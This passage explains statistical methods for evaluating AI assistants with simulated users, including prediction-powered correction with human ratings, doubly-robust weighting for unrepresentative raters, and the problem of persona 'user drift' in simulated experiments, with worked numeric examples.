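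At the lower correlation, simulation may not save money. At SimulatorArena's prices for math tutoring, 10,000 simulated conversations would cost about $900, while getting the same precision from 32 more conversations with people would cost about $170. A developer could get most of the benefit from 1,000 simulated conversations for $90, but the saving would be small. At a correlation of 0.8, the 10,000 simulated conversations would add as much precision as about 350 human conversations, which would cost nearly $1,900.

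A cleverer formula is unlikely to help much. Chen and colleagues show that when both the rating and the prediction are yes-or-no answers, no unbiased method can do better in large samples. For other ratings, some improvement is possible when the relationship between simulated and human scores is curved.

The correlation that matters here is between individual ratings, not between the averages of different assistants. The random simulator from the start of this section has an exact average but a correlation of 0 with people's choices, so adding it to 200 human ratings would make the estimate no more precise. Its average alone would have been correct, but nobody could have known that without asking people.

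Developers usually want to compare two assistants rather than score one. If each person rates both, the same formula applies to the differences between their ratings. Suppose a simulator can tell easy requests, which both assistants handle well, from hard ones, which both handle badly. Its ratings of each assistant might correlate with people's at 0.8. But if it is poor at telling which assistant handled a particular request better, the correlation between the differences might be only 0.1, and adding the simulator would make 200 human comparisons only about as informative as 202. A simulator can also predict differences better than it predicts the ratings themselves, as Chen and colleagues point out.

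For tests of personalization, this correlation could determine whether simulation is worth using. In PRISM-X, individual tuning scored 1.46 points out of 100 higher than pooled tuning. If the difference between one person's ratings of two such assistants has a standard deviation of 25 points, a study with only human ratings would need about 2,300 comparisons to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. Adding unlimited simulated comparisons would reduce the number of human comparisons needed to about 2,280 at a correlation of 0.1, about 1,990 at 0.37, and about 830 at 0.8.

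### What the correction takes for granted

The paired cases and the large set must both come from the population the developer wants to know about. A benchmark of invented personas doesn't meet this requirement. If the 10,000 cases come from personas like those in PersonaLens and the 200 from real users, the gap between 4.2 and 4.3 may only reflect differences between invented and real people. The large set should instead contain real users' profiles and requests, with only their ratings missing.

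The simulator also has to work the same way in both sets. SimulatorArena's profiles, for example, came from the conversations being simulated. Profiles like these would be available only for the 200 people who held conversations, so the correction would measure the error of a better-informed simulator than the one that rated the other 10,000 cases. For a similar reason, developers shouldn't train the simulator on the same human ratings they use to correct it, unless they split the data so that it never predicts a rating it was trained on.

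Finally, the 200 people must report the outcome of interest. If they rate only their satisfaction, the correction cannot estimate their loneliness a month later.

Even when all of this holds, the method corrects only the average. Subtracting half a point from every simulated rating leaves the ratings in the same order, so if the simulated Ana preferred the wrong dinner plan before the correction, she will still prefer it afterward.

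### When the raters are not the users

Volunteers and paid raters rarely match an assistant's users, and some give up before they finish. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, extend the correction to such samples. They first train a model to predict human ratings from the rater's characteristics, the text, and a rating by a language model that plays a persona with those characteristics. They average its predictions over the target users, then add a correction based on the human raters:

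estimate = average prediction for the target users + average of [weight × (human rating − prediction)] for the raters

A rater's weight is the share of target users who are like that rater, divided by the share of such people in the sample, and divided again by the chance that such a rater finishes the task. Suppose that half of an assistant's users are under 35, that 160 of the 200 raters are, and that everyone finishes. The average prediction for the target users is 4.2. Younger raters score the assistant 0.2 points below the prediction, and older raters score it 1 point below. An unweighted correction would subtract 0.36 and give 3.84. The weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for younger raters and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for older ones, which raises the correction to 0.6 and lowers the estimate to 3.6.

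Guerdan and colleagues call the method doubly robust because one good component can make up for a poor one. If the predictions are right on average for each group, the gaps average zero and the weights hardly matter. If the weights are right, the correction removes the error in the predictions. The bias depends on the product of the errors in the predictions and the weights, so two moderately good models can be enough.

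The variance again has two parts. The first is the variance of the predictions divided by the number of target cases, and the second is the average of (weight × gap)² divided by the number of raters. Because the weights are squared, a few heavily weighted raters can make the estimate much noisier. In the example, if the ratings vary equally in both age groups, the 200 raters are only as informative as 128 raters with the right mix of ages.

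The researchers tested the method on deliberately unrepresentative samples. In a test based on PRISM conversations, the method's 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true average 93 percent of the time, while those from *PPI++*, which assumes a representative sample, never did. In a test based on DICES, a dataset in which people rate the safety of chatbot conversations, the figures were 86 and 1 percent. The PRISM result is weaker evidence because GPT-5 supplied the "human" ratings, whereas the DICES ratings came from people. When real language models played the DICES raters, the correlation between their ratings and the human ratings ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4o mini to 0.43 for GPT-5, and the better-correlated models gave more reliable intervals.

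The method assumes that people in the sample and people in the target group who share the same recorded characteristics would, on average, give the same text the same ratings. That is hard to believe when outsiders rate answers written for somebody else. In *ConvApparel*, outsiders who read the conversations predicted shoppers' satisfaction poorly. Weighting such outsiders by age or education wouldn't solve this problem, because they still wouldn't have been the ones shopping.

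### Why a simulated experiment is not a randomized one

Experiments with simulated users can have the same persona try both versions of an assistant, which is meant to remove the differences there would be between two groups of people. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) argues that this works only partly, because the persona may become a different person in each version.

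A persona leaves most of a person's traits unspecified, and a language model fills them in from context. In one example from Lin and colleagues, a simulated 30-year-old man talks to two health coaches, one technical and one more general. The model may turn him into a serious athlete to suit the technical coach and a less active man to suit the other, which they call user drift.

Drift can create an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose half of all 30-year-old men are athletes, and athletes rate both coaches 3 while other men rate both 4. Each coach would average 3.5 with real men. If the simulated man becomes an athlete 80 percent of the time with the technical coach and 20 percent of the time with the other, the coaches will average 3.2 and 3.8.

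In a randomized experiment, such as an A/B test, chance decides which coach each person gets. In an observational study, people choose for themselves, and athletes may be more likely to choose the technical coach. Language models learn mostly from text about people who made their own choices, so they associate the technical coach with athletes. A simulated experiment is a real experiment on the language model, because the researcher controls what it reads. As evidence about people, though, it has the weakness of an observational study, since differences in outcomes may come from who tends to choose each coach rather than from the coach itself.

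Lin and colleagues test for drift by asking simulated users about traits that the assistant cannot have changed, such as their race, citizenship or political party. They measure how much the answers differ between the two conditions using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares of each answer. If 80 percent of the simulated men call themselves athletes with one coach and 20 percent with the other, the distance is (0.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.6. Even without drift, random noise makes the distance slightly greater than zero.

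The test covered six models, with personas that initially specified only age and sex. In one experiment, simulated users answered a political survey question after reading a leading statement. In two others, an assistant praised or criticized a book or film, and the simulated users said how likely they were to read or watch it. Most of the models drifted, though two of the smaller ones hardly drifted when discussing films.

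To reduce the drift, the researchers asked simulated users under both conditions about further traits, picked one set of answers at random for each persona, and added it to the persona before running the experiment again. Adding general details such as region, income and education sometimes increased the drift. Details related to the question usually reduced it, though not for every model. The estimated effects changed over the first few rounds and then settled, which suggests that drift had distorted the original estimates. But the researchers didn't compare the new estimates with the effects on real people, so it's unknown whether the new estimates were more accurate.

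Drift may be especially harmful in tests of personalization, because a personalized answer often contains cues about who the user is supposed to be, which the simulated user can adopt. If an assistant wrongly concludes that Ana is learning French and adds some French vocabulary to a recipe, the real Ana would be puzzled. A simulated Ana whose persona doesn't mention languages might start acting like a student of French and thank the assistant. The generic answer would contain no such cue, so personalization would look better than it is. Lin and colleagues did not test this, but their questions about fixed traits would be an easy way to check.

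In one of the company studies by Zhu and colleagues, 50 personas used a car assistant, and each had a twin with the same background and travel priorities. One twin volunteered its preferences and the other revealed them only when asked. When the task was to cancel a stop on a route, the assistant satisfied the more forthcoming twin's preferences 18 to 44 percentage points more often, depending on which model played the users. The researchers kept the written personas the same within each pair, but could not control what the model added to them. Zhu and colleagues' personas were far more detailed than the ones Lin and colleagues started with, which may have reduced the drift.

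Besides drift, even small errors in a simulator can distort an effect if they differ between the groups being compared, as Hullman and colleagues explain. They cite a demonstration in which predicted labels were 90 percent accurate, but 95 percent confidence intervals based on them contained the true effect only about 40 percent of the time.

They also cite a replication of 156 psychology and management experiments, in which language models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects found in people. But the models also produced significant effects in up to 83 percent of the cases where people had shown none. If one model had both rates, a significant result from it would be no evidence of an effect in people. Some of the human studies may have been too small to detect real effects, but that is unlikely to explain such a high rate.

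A small human experiment can correct for drift along with the simulator's other errors. If 200 people try both versions of an assistant in random order, the weighted correction can use the difference between each person's two ratings. If the simulator exaggerates the benefit by a constant amount, that error cancels out, as the half-point of generosity did. If drift has left the simulated differences unrelated to people's, the best weight for the simulated data is close to zero, and the estimate depends almost entirely on the 200 people.
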